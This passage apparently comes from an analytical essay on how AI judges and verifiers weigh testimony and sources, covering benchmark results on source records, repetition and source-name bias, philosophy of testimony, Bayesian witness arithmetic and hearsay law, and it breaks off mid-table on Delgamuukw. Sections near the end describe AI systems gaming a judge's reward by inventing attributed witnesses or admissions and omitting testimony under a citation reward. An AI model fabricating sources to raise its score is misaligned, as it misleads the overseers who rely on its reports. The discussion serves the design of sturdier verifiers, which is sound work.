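D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises any change due to repetition. Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media users.

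The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency disagreed with a social media user, and from 45.9 points to 9.6 when the information conflicting with the agency's had no source. The model's preference for the agency over an unsourced table also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, but its preference for the agency over a social media user rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

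The method preserves most of the teacher's preferences, whether or not they are warranted. In a test this simple, a program could also have deleted the duplicate tables. But real copies are often reworded, and two similar reports may come from separate witnesses, so deleting one could discard evidence.

### When the judge knows a source's record

The sources in those experiments had no history. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, supplied one. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In the main comparison, eight earlier reports from each source had been checked. One source had been right 7 times out of 8 and the other 4 times out of 8. The researchers then exchanged the two records and left everything else unchanged:

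history effect = P(model chooses B, when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B, when A's source has the better record)

In a separate request, the researchers asked which source had the better record. The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column gives the size of the change when they reversed the order of two reports in the text without altering the times of the events.

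| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging records (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

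Eight of the 13 models could say which source had been right more often, but they differed in whether they acted on it. GPT-6 Sol followed the better source every time, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice. The other five models identified the better source less reliably, and the smallest often gave answers in an unusable format.

The records allow a rough estimate of how much the exchange should matter. With two possible values, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. A source that is right 7 times out of 8 has a ratio of (7/8) ÷ (1/8) = 7. If both values were equally likely beforehand, the better source's value has odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. Eight cases are a small sample, and a common correction that adds one success and one failure to each record lowers the odds to 4 to 1. With either estimate,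 a judge that must pick one value should always pick the better source's, which gives a history effect of 100 points. The judge's confidence should change by less than that, but the test measures only choices.

However, the two values may not have been equally likely. The scenarios also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day. Let c be the probability, before either report, that the binder has moved since then. If the better source reports that it moved, then

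odds that it moved = 7 × c ÷ (1 − c)

These odds exceed 1 only if c is above 1/8. A judge that thought binders seldom move could reasonably stick with the earlier location regardless of which source had the better record, giving it a history effect of 0. In this test, the current reports also gave only part of the binder's identifier, so they might have been about another binder, which makes ignoring them easier to defend. The scenarios have no official right answer, so a history effect of 0 or 100 doesn't by itself prove that a model weighs sources well or badly.

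The effect of text order is easier to judge. A model whose choices change by 44 points when two paragraphs are swapped is making a mistake, because the order of the paragraphs is not evidence of where a binder is.

The scores near 100% also overstate how well the models could compare the sources' records. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal, and GPT-5.4 did so only 4.3% of the time. On a separate set of questions, Qwen3.5-27B gave both exact counts correctly in 54.5% of cases. But failure to recognise the better source does not explain the weak response to these records. Qwen3.5-27B's history effect stayed at 0.7 points when the researchers counted only scenarios where it had identified that source correctly.

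### Two reports from one observation

The same benchmark tests whether models distinguish independent reports from copies. The researchers first repeated a report, then had a second person pass on the same observation, and finally had the second person report a separate observation. The scenario stated where each report came from. The table shows how far each step shifted the model's choices, in points.

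| Model | Repeating the report | A second person passing it on | A separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

The first two steps should have no effect, because the messengers in these scenarios pass on observations faithfully and add nothing. The third should have a large effect. If each observation had a likelihood ratio of 7, two separate observations would have a combined ratio of 49, compared with 7 for one observation reported by two people. GPT-5.4 came closest to this pattern, although it barely responded to a source's record. Plain repetition raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating of a claim somewhat and lowered GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points.

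The results also depended on what else the scenario contained. Another part of the benchmark varied the source's record, the clarity of its current evidence and the independence of the reports together. In those scenarios, independence changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. The source's record alone changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, so the other factors could have little effect. A developer choosing a judge therefore cannot assume that a model that weighs records well will also notice when two reports share an origin.

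A judge can discount a council notice that rests on the keeper's phone call only if the prompt reveals the call. These scenarios always included that information, but web pages often don't show where their claims came from.

### Adding a weighting rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. The first condition left the prompt unchanged, and the others inserted a short text just before the final question. One text was a ledger that arranged the relevant facts by source and by origin. Another restated the same facts in prose, and a third was filler, about as long as the ledger but irrelevant to the case. The last condition added a general rule to the ledger.

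Under the rule, the model had to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether the reports were independent and when the events happened. Repeated reports from one piece of evidence did not count as independent, and the model was not supposed to decide the answer by text order alone. The rule did not favour either value. The table gives the history effect in points across all 500 scenarios.

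| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, repeating the facts helped, arranging them in a ledger added little or nothing, and the rule had the largest effect. Repeating the facts added no new evidence. If Qwen3.5-27B had ignored the sources' records on the assumption that binders seldom move, repeating them should not have changed its choices by 25 points. Its original lack of response was therefore probably not a considered judgement. Nobody ran this test on Qwen3.8-27B.

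The 9-billion-parameter model never started using the records, but the rule raised its response to a separate observation from 36 points to 58. The larger models also became less sensitive to text order, though much of that improvement came from the irrelevant filler rather than from better reasoning about evidence. The filler cut the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16.

When a trusted record settled the matter, all three models answered correctly every time, with or without the added text, so the rule did not distract them from decisive evidence. But it did not correct every error. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by about 1 point with no added text and by 17 points with the rule, although the rule should have made repetition irrelevant. The 17-point change was in the opposite direction to the effect of a separate observation.

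A rule of this kind is easy to add to a judge's prompt and worth trying. But the rule names the features that the test varies, so a larger effect partly measures how closely the judge follows the rule. The unsettled scenarios have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show that the rule makes verdicts more accurate. Real judges also rarely receive a checked record of eight earlier reports, and nobody has kept one for the keeper at Marrow Lane.

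### The same argument under different names

A source's name can also change how a model rates an argument whose full text it can read. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarises the preregistered study *The Argument and the Letterhead*. The study used six short arguments, one on each side of three topics: AI policy in the United States, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing (the "debt brake"), and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator rated arguments attributed to different organisations, producing 2,976 usable ratings. Each rating came from a separate request, so a model could not compare its answer with an earlier one.

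The table shows GPT-6 Sol's average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two arguments about AI policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans is a student group.

| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy should focus on national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| AI policy should focus on civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

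The national-security argument lost almost half its score under CODEPINK's name, while the civil-rights argument scored about the same under both. If the model simply preferred one organisation, its ratings would follow this form:

rating = quality of the argument + preference for the source

Subtracting an argument's rating under one source from its rating under the other cancels out the argument's quality. If the source's name had a fixed effect, this difference would be the same for both arguments. The study therefore measures the interaction, which is the first difference minus the second. It is −0.301, so the effect of the name depends on the argument that appears under it. Neither a fixed preference for College Republicans nor a difference in quality between the two texts can explain this result.

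Loi suggests that the models respond to how well an argument fits the position expected of its source. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had an interaction larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator stayed below that level on every pair tested, though this does not prove that sources have no effect on them. Expected political side cannot fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded differently to AfD and Junge Liberale, two German organisations that the study had placed on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

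A reader might reasonably doubt that CODEPINK wrote an argument for putting national security first, but that doubt does not justify the lower rating. The score was supposed to measure the argument's strength, which is the same even if the name is wrong. Loi found doubts about the source in some of the models' written assessments of the argument, though such explanations may not reflect what produced the score. A source's expertise could legitimately matter where an argument relies on facts that the judge cannot check. The study cannot rule out this explanation because it did not vary expertise, familiarity and expected position separately. It also has no ratings without a source, so it does not show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the other name raised it.

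An earlier, exploratory audit found that an unexpected source could raise or lower a rating. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rating of 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping the debt brake, but 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another run, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. It explained that such a change of mind suggested strong economic grounds. Either reaction might be sensible, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them. The ratings in each run came from one continuous conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

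### Nationality and media outlets

Germani and Spitale (2025) found a similar effect with nationality in four AI systems. The University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, an account of this research, reports that the systems largely agreed with one another when texts had no named source. Agreement with a text dropped sharply when the prompt falsely credited it to "a person from China", even in the Chinese model DeepSeek. Loi retells an example in which DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position.

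That may be a reasonable guess about what the person believes, but it is not a reason to reject the statement. The label gives no information about the writer's knowledge or honesty, and the text did not change, so a drop from 85% to 0% is very hard to justify as a judgement of the statement's merits. This example does not establish that the models are generally hostile to Chinese people, because the mismatch between the supposed author and the statement could also explain the drop.

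Names of media outlets are a harder case because outlets do differ in reliability. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied which 2024 news articles language models cited on political questions. The models cited left-leaning sources notably more often than ordinary retrieval systems did. Controlled experiments showed that this was due to the outlets rather than the slant of the articles. The models recognised an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but had trouble inferring them from an article's text.

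Citing the favoured outlets more often could be justified if they were more accurate, but labels for political leaning don't measure accuracy. Researchers would need to check the outlets' reports on the same kinds of claim and compare the error rates with the models' preferences. Even if the favoured outlets proved more accurate, a judge that relied on an outlet's name would give too much credit to a careless article from a good newspaper and too little to a careful article from a bad one.

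## When testimony should count as evidence

The experiments on source labels measured how far a name moves a model's verdict, but most could not establish how far it should. For the bridge keeper's account, that depends on what makes testimony (a person's statement offered as a reason to believe what it says) worth believing. People would not know their own dates of birth without testimony, as Pigden remarks in *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony*, which discusses a 1992 book by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. AI systems increasingly pass on such knowledge, a change that Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) examine in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*.

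Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing what they say, or may believe it until there is reason for doubt. Anyone writing an evidence rule for a verifier has to choose one of these positions or one in between.

### Trust that experience has earned

David Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that reasoning from testimony is common, useful and even necessary to human life, but that it rests only on experience. Without experience, we would have no reason to connect the words "the bridge is closed" with a closed bridge. People rely on such words because they have found that human memory is fairly good, that most people tend to tell the truth, and that liars feel shame when caught.

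Trust in testimony should therefore depend on the circumstances. Hume is suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character, or have an interest in what they say. He also distrusts testimony given hesitantly or too forcefully, although an assertive tone persuaded the model in *Position Matters More Than Channel*.

The modern version of Hume's position is called reductionism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionism holds that to justifiably believe a report, a hearer needs positive reasons to think it reliable, and those reasons can't themselves rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated reason to think the report false or unlikely. The best argument for requiring positive reasons is that without this requirement, people could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely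 because they knew of no reason to doubt the blog.

Hume writes that "we" have found reports to match the facts, but Coady objects that each of us has checked very few, and that we know what other people found only because they told us. To confirm what Alice says about medicine, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and then ask somebody else about Bill. Some reductionists reply that a hearer only needs reasons to trust the particular speaker on that occasion. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

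Hume has defenders. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that observation gives us knowledge of human nature, and that this knowledge justifies our trust in testimony. If so, a traveller who has learned from a few dozen acquaintances how people usually behave can apply that knowledge to a stranger. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* goes further, arguing that Coady misreads Hume and has the weaker theory. O'Brien (2020) doubts that Hume was a reductionist at all, because of what Hume says about historical testimony in the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*.

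Faulkner's reply works for the bridge keeper but is weaker for an AI system that reports what the keeper said, because a judge can learn little about a language model from knowing about human memory and shame. But a developer can avoid Coady's circle more easily than a traveller can. The developer could have the system make a thousand recorded phone calls and compare its reports with the recordings. This would measure how faithfully the system reports what people say, though not whether those people were right.

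### Trust as the default

Thomas Reid took the other side in a 1764 inquiry included in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He thought nature gives people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others say. Even the greatest liars, he claimed, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He also held that human judgement is "by nature inclined to the side of belief" and stays there until something weighs against it.

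Reid's best argument is that if people learned to trust by reasoning from experience, small children would trust least and experienced adults most. But children believe everything they are told until someone deceives them. A child who demanded proof first could not be taught anything. A speaker's promise to be honest could not give the hearer a reason to start trusting either, because a hearer who relies on the promise already trusts the speaker's word.

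This explains how people come to trust, but not why they are right to. Reid's answer is that a benevolent Author of Nature designed the two dispositions to fit together. Coady argues from language instead. If most reports were false, people's words would rarely match what was in front of them, and it isn't clear that the words would be reports or that a child could learn their meaning. Communication therefore requires speakers to be mostly honest and to agree about what anyone can observe. Coady does not extend this argument to theories or hidden matters. It covers reports of a locked gate or water on a deck, but may not cover the keeper's opinion that bad drainage upstream caused the flood.

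Pigden answers with a thought experiment in which a scientist keeps brains in vats from birth and feeds them a shared illusion. The brains could teach one another a language and honestly describe the trees they seemed to see, but their reports would be false. A more realistic case is a community that habitually lies to outsiders about its religion, and the outsiders understand what the lies mean. Pigden concludes that no general argument proves testimony reliable, which seems right. Even if one did, it would help a verifier little, because it would show only that most testimony about observable things is true, and the verifier has to decide about one report.

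Default trust can also lead to gullibility. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Believing the report seems irrational, because the finder has no idea whether such writers tell the truth. A default rule would still permit belief, because the finder has no evidence against the report.

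Reid's own argument limits the default of trusting testimony. He says that people lie only when tempted and otherwise tell the truth by instinct. A bridge keeper with nothing to gain by lying has no such temptation. But if an AI system's reward rises whenever a judge believes it, the system has something like a temptation to lie in every answer. So followers of both Reid and Hume should agree that Reid's reasons for trusting the keeper don't extend to the system's report of what the keeper said.

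### Speakers who do not believe their own words

Many philosophers hold that a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. Lackey rejects this and argues that the evidence comes from the speaker's statement rather than the speaker's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells two of her cases. In the first, a creationist teacher does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but has read the textbooks and teaches that it did. The pupils seem to learn a fact that their teacher does not know. In the second, an optometrist wrongly tells a patient that eye drops have made her sight unreliable. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells a friend. She does not know that the badger was there, because she was not entitled to trust her eyes, but her friend knows it from her testimony, having never heard the warning.

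Lackey's own theory requires the speaker to be a reliable source in fact. It also requires the hearer to have some positive reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. These requirements exclude the notebook, but they don't require a toddler to check whether its parents are reliable.

Lackey's theory suits AI systems well because a verifier can apply it without settling the disputed question of whether language models believe anything. If a system's reports of phone calls match the recordings, those reports are good evidence of what people said, whatever goes on inside the model.

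A critic could reply that the pupils learn from the textbook authors, who did know, and that the teacher only carries the message. This reply does not work for the badger case, because nobody further back knew about the badger. The more serious difficulty for a verifier is a practical one: nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it came from a reliable process. "The keeper locked the gate at six" reads the same whether an AI system transcribed it or made it up. The patient's friend believed her about the badger because of what he knew about her. A judge likewise needs information about the speaker, or about the process that produced the text, so it still has to ask about sources under Lackey's theory.

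Testimony can also fail to give knowledge because of the hearer. Another of Lackey's characters, Quinn, believes everything his friend Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but would have believed him just as firmly despite overwhelming evidence that he was joking. Lackey denies that Quinn knows Kevin is moving. A verifier that passed every sentence beginning "a witness confirmed" would have the same defect, even when the witness was real.

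### Counting witnesses

These philosophers disagree about what entitles a judge to treat a witness as reliable, but on all their views the calculation is the same once the judge has estimated how reliable the witness is. The keeper in the earlier calculation had a probability of only 0.04 of reporting a closure that had not happened. Suppose a more ordinary witness, a passing walker, reports that the bridge was closed on 3 March with probability 0.8 if it was and 0.1 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so one such report raises a prior of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, to odds of 2 to 1.

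| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 |
| One witness | 8 | 0.67 |
| Two independent witnesses | 8 × 8 = 64 | 0.94 |
| Two people who both repeat one witness | 8 | 0.67 |
| A web page that quotes one witness | 8 | 0.67 |

The repeated reports and the web page add nothing, because they all rest on the walker's one observation.

Reid saw why independence matters when he wrote that the number of witnesses and the impossibility of collusion between them can give testimony an "irresistible strength". But witnesses can make the same mistake without colluding. Suppose half of the walker's false reports come from a misleading sign that would fool any passer-by, and the remaining errors are independent. If the bridge was open, the chance that two walkers both report a closure rises from 0.01 to about 0.053. Their joint likelihood ratio falls from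 64 to about 12, and the probability of the closure from 0.94 to 0.75. A judge therefore needs to know where each report came from. Professional fact-checkers consider this, but Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos found in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023) that only 31% of the much-cited papers proposing to replace fact-checkers retrieved any evidence.

Hume's famous rule about miracles also fits this arithmetic. Testimony can establish a miracle, he says, only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. In terms of probabilities, a report is more likely true than false when

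prior × P(report, if true) > (1 − prior) × P(report, if false)

For the walker, the two sides are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the report passes. If the event had a prior of one in a thousand, the same report would leave its probability below 1%, and it would take four independent witnesses of this quality to reach about 80%.

Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", because he had only ever seen water as a liquid and needed very strong testimony to believe it could freeze. The prince was wrong, but he did not commit a false rejection, because the evidence he had was inadequate. A verifier that doubts one witness to an astonishing event may be in the same position. But one ordinary witness is enough to make an unsurprising event, such as the closure of a footbridge in a wet month, more likely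 than not.

Testimony loses force as it passes from person to person, a point that Hume takes from the clergyman John Tillotson. For an AI system that reports a witness, the main danger is invention. Suppose the system always passes on the walker's report of a closure if there was one. If there was none, it invents one with probability i, whether or not the bridge was closed. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.8 + 0.2i) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9i)

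| Probability of inventing the report (i) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Even a small rate of invention noticeably weakens the evidence. If the bridge was open, the walker usually reports no closure, so the system has many chances to invent one. An independently published quotation or a recording would make invention less likely, but it could at most restore the original ratio of 8.

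### Discounting a format and discounting a person

Rejecting good testimony can also be unfair to the person who gave it. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the concept of testimonial injustice, which occurs when hearers find a speaker less credible because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the example of Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to draw its water from a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. The authorities repeatedly dismissed them, which wronged the residents and deprived everyone else of information they needed. The crisis gained national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

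A verifier that ignores all unpublished speech does not fit Fricker's definition, which requires prejudice about the speaker's identity. It would discount a phone call from the bridge keeper, the mayor or a professor of hydrology alike. A developer can check this by changing the speaker and the format separately. If the verifier credits the keeper's words once they are on a web page but does not credit the mayor's phone call, the format is responsible. If it credits the mayor's phone call but not the keeper's, Fricker's concept may apply, unless the mayor was better placed to know. The drop in agreement with texts attributed to "a person from China" is closer to her definition, because it depended on the speaker's identity.

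An unprejudiced rule can still do similar damage. A mayor's statements often appear online the same day, while few people write down what a tenant says. In Flint, a verifier restricted to official pages and published measurements would probably have sided with the authorities until the researchers reported their findings. Fricker's account includes structural power, which lies in cultural norms and material inequality rather than in anyone's deliberate acts. Unequal access to publication is a plausible example. But calling the format rule testimonial injustice would wrongly suggest that the remedy is to remove prejudice from the judge, when what would help the tenant is having their account recorded. If a developer learns whom the rule excludes and keeps it because those people don't seem worth hearing, that would be prejudice, even though the rule never mentions identity.

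Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's concept to generative AI. In what they call amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces social prejudices from its training data, and people then believe the model over the group it discredits. The algorithm gets too much credibility and the speaker too little. Verifiers could contribute to this even if the judge isn't prejudiced. If a reader takes a verdict of "not enough information" on the keeper's claim as a finding against the keeper, the keeper loses credibility even though nobody found evidence against the claim.

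People can also exploit suspicion to discredit real evidence. Kay and colleagues describe a candidate for the US Congress who falsely called the video of George Floyd's murder a deepfake. A verifier that distrusts anything without official confirmation would make such accusations easier, so refusing to credit witnesses is not necessarily the safe choice.

People who are used to being disbelieved can also stop testifying, which Kay and colleagues call "testimonial smothering," a term from Kristie Dotson. A citation reward can similarly lead an AI system to leave testimony out. Under DR Tulu's formula, an answer received a higher reward for omitting the keeper's account than for reporting it honestly.

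### Loi's case against source-blind judging

Loi's experiments on source names were part of a larger argument in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (revised October 2026) that developers should write an "epistemic constitution" for AI systems. This would be a set of explicit, contestable rules for weighing evidence, using information about sources and expressing confidence. The idea comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains models using written principles about helpfulness and harm.

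One candidate for such a rule is source-blind evaluation, judging a claim or argument without regard to who makes it. Loi accepts this rule for anything a judge can inspect. A proof's validity, for example, does not depend on who wrote it. But a judge cannot inspect what the keeper saw on 3 March, so the keeper's access to the bridge, possible motives and past accuracy are part of the evidence. A source-blind judge would discard them.

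Loi pays particular attention to people who speak against their own interests, such as a tobacco executive who admits smoking is harmful. To see why this can matter, suppose there are two witnesses: a council manager who loses a bonus whenever a bridge closes, and a campaigner who wants the council to replace it.

| Who reports the closure | P(report, if closed) | P(report, if open) | Likelihood ratio |
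|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who loses a bonus | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |
| Campaigner for a new bridge | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 |

The manager is less likely to admit a closure, but an admission is much stronger evidence. A judge that doesn't consider the source has to treat the two reports alike.

The statement earns extra credit only if the manager really said it, saying it really harmed the manager's interests, and the judge knows enough about the situation to assess that harm. An apparent sacrifice can be a persuasive tactic. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to admit a weakness before presenting a strong case, because audiences take the admission as a sign of honesty. The judge must also base expectations about what a speaker would normally say on documented commitments and past statements. Basing them on stereotypes would reproduce the injustice that Fricker describes.

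Loi's most useful proposal is to separate three judgements that models tend to mix: whether the attribution is authentic, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the argument is strong. GPT-6 Sol may have rated the national-security argument as weaker under CODEPINK's name because the attribution seemed doubtful.

Many arguments need more than one of these judgements. Suppose an AI system argues that flooding closed the bridge because the deck floods when the river gauge reads 2.0 metres, the gauge read 2.1 metres at 5.40, and the keeper saw water on the deck and locked the gate at six. A judge can check the comparison of the figures and the order of the times without knowing who supplied them. To assess what the keeper saw, the judge needs to consider whether the keeper is credible and whether the system phoned the keeper at all. If the judge doubts that the call took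 place, it should lower its confidence in the conclusion but not its rating of the reasoning. Loi also wants the judge to state how it treated each part of the argument, so that others can object.

Loi does not want to reduce this to a fixed table of credits and penalties, because the downside of an unexpected statement varies with the speaker and the setting. Adapting a standard from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Loi proposes that an AI system should follow policies that nobody who shares the aim of a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject. Two systems might follow the same constitution and reach different verdicts, which Loi considers appropriate. That may be tolerable in a public debate, but in training it would make an answer's reward depend on which judge read it, so a developer would need more definite rules than Loi provides.

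Nobody has tested whether models can keep the three judgements apart, and Loi leaves such tests to future work. A short weighting rule worked with two Qwen models, which gives some reason for optimism, but nobody knows whether it made their verdicts more accurate.

### Names that anyone can forge

Source-blind rules are harder to manipulate, and Loi's argument does not remove that advantage. If a judge gives extra credit to the council manager's testimony, an AI system can raise its score by writing "the manager admitted". Under a truly source-blind rule, changing the name cannot change the score. Loi includes "gaming resistance" among the constitution's eight principles, meaning that equivalent framings should receive stable judgements. Loi also tells judges to express uncertainty when an attribution is doubtful. But a principle does not give the judge a way to tell a real admission from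 an invented one.

Both policies have drawbacks. Suppose half of the AI systems that might report a walker speak to one and report the answer accurately, while the other half always claim that a walker confirmed the closure. A judge that cannot tell them apart should expect such a report with probability 0.9 if the bridge was closed and 0.55 if it was open. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.29. If the judge could identify an honest report, the ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise to 0.67. Requiring the walker's name would not help, because the dishonest systems could copy it. If the judge gave every report with a named walker a ratio of 8, invented reports would get as much credit as honest ones, and training would make them more common.

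If the judge can authenticate the attribution, perhaps with a recording of the call or by phoning the walker back, it can give the honest report its full ratio of 8 and discard the invented ones. The value of knowing a source therefore depends heavily on how hard the attribution is to forge. In open debate, public figures can deny false quotations, which gives their names some protection. That protection is missing when a model in training produces answers that nobody outside the company reads, as it may do thousands of times, or when it invents a walker, since no real person exists to deny the report.

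A judge that ignores where reports come from is also easier to manipulate through repetition, because it cannot tell two witnesses from one witness with two accounts. Repetition sways many models even when they can see the sources.

Loi's argument is therefore strongest when someone other than the system under evaluation has confirmed who said what. When that system supplies the attribution itself and nobody can check it, a judge should give little or no extra credit for the named source. But the judge should record the underlying claim as unresolved, because an unverifiable phone call is not evidence that the bridge was open.

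## How courts and Wikipedia treat unwritten evidence

Courts and Wikipedia both have written rules for claims that rest on somebody's word. American courts usually prefer live testimony to a written statement because lawyers can question a witness in person. Wikipedia prefers a written source because its readers can look it up, whereas they cannot question a witness. Both have also had to decide how to treat knowledge that a community has never written down.

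### The hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it. The definition in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) covers writing and deliberate gestures as well as speech. The same statement can be hearsay when offered for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a council clerk testifies that the bridge keeper phoned to say the deck was under water. This is hearsay if the council offers it to prove that the bridge flooded, but not if the council offers it only to explain why the clerk posted a closure notice. The call explains the clerk's action even if the keeper was wrong. The notice is also hearsay if the council offers it to prove the closure, although courts admit many public records under an exception.

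The reasons for the hearsay rule start with the ways a witness can be unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early memo from the body that drafted the federal rules, describes three. The witness may have perceived the event inaccurately or not at all. The witness's memory may have changed or been constructed since the event. Or the witness may use words in an unusual sense, so that listeners misunderstand an accurate memory. Some writers add insincerity as a fourth.

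Courts try to limit these errors by having witnesses testify under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. If the keeper stays at home and the clerk repeats the call, the keeper has sworn nothing, nobody can watch the keeper speak, and nobody can ask the keeper whether it was really the 3rd. In its official notes, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with the rules, the committee thought that oaths might have lost some of their force, and it described faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". It also conceded that some evidence given without the three conditions is much better than some evidence given under them. It thought that excluding all hearsay would be "clear folly" where the alternative is no evidence at all.

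Courts therefore admit hearsay if the circumstances reduce one of its usual weaknesses. Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a study guide, lists the main exceptions. If the keeper described the flood to the clerk while watching it, the clerk could repeat the description as a "present sense impression", since the keeper had no time to forget. Someone who makes an "excited utterance", under the stress of a startling event, has little time to invent a story. Patients have good reason to describe their symptoms accurately to a doctor, so courts admit those descriptions too. Other exceptions cover dying declarations and earlier testimony from witnesses who are now unavailable.

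If a court admitted the keeper's words under one of these exceptions, lawyers could still question the clerk about the call, but when an AI system reports the call, no person vouches for it. The federal definition of hearsay covers only a person's statements, so an AI system's report may not count as hearsay, though the reasons for caution apply to it at least as strongly.

The committee considered letting judges weigh each hearsay statement on its merits, much as one would with a likelihood ratio. It rejected the idea partly because rulings would depend too much on the individual judge, and lawyers could not predict them or prepare for trial. Developers have a similar reason to prefer fixed rules as long as swapping two paragraphs can change an AI judge's verdict. But the best argument for a strict rule is fairness to the other side, who could otherwise lose a case because of a statement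 by someone they never had a chance to question.

### Oral history in Delgamuukw

A strict rule is hardest on people whose history is oral. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), a Supreme Court of Canada case, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en, two Indigenous nations, claimed 58,000 square kilometres of the province. To establish title, they had to prove that their ancestors occupied the land when Britain asserted sovereignty in 1846. The trial judge heard 61 witnesses over 318 days.

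Much of the chiefs' evidence was oral. Gitksan Houses are kinship groups whose membership passes through the mother. Each House has an *adaawk*, a body of sacred tradition about its ancestors, history and territory. The Wet'suwet'en have the *kungax*, a song, dance or performance that ties them to their land. The chiefs also offered ordinary family recollections and sworn statements of each House's territory. The table shows what the trial judge did with each kind of evidence and why the Supreme Court disagreed.

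| Evidence | Trial judge's treatment | Supreme Court's objection |
|---|---|---|
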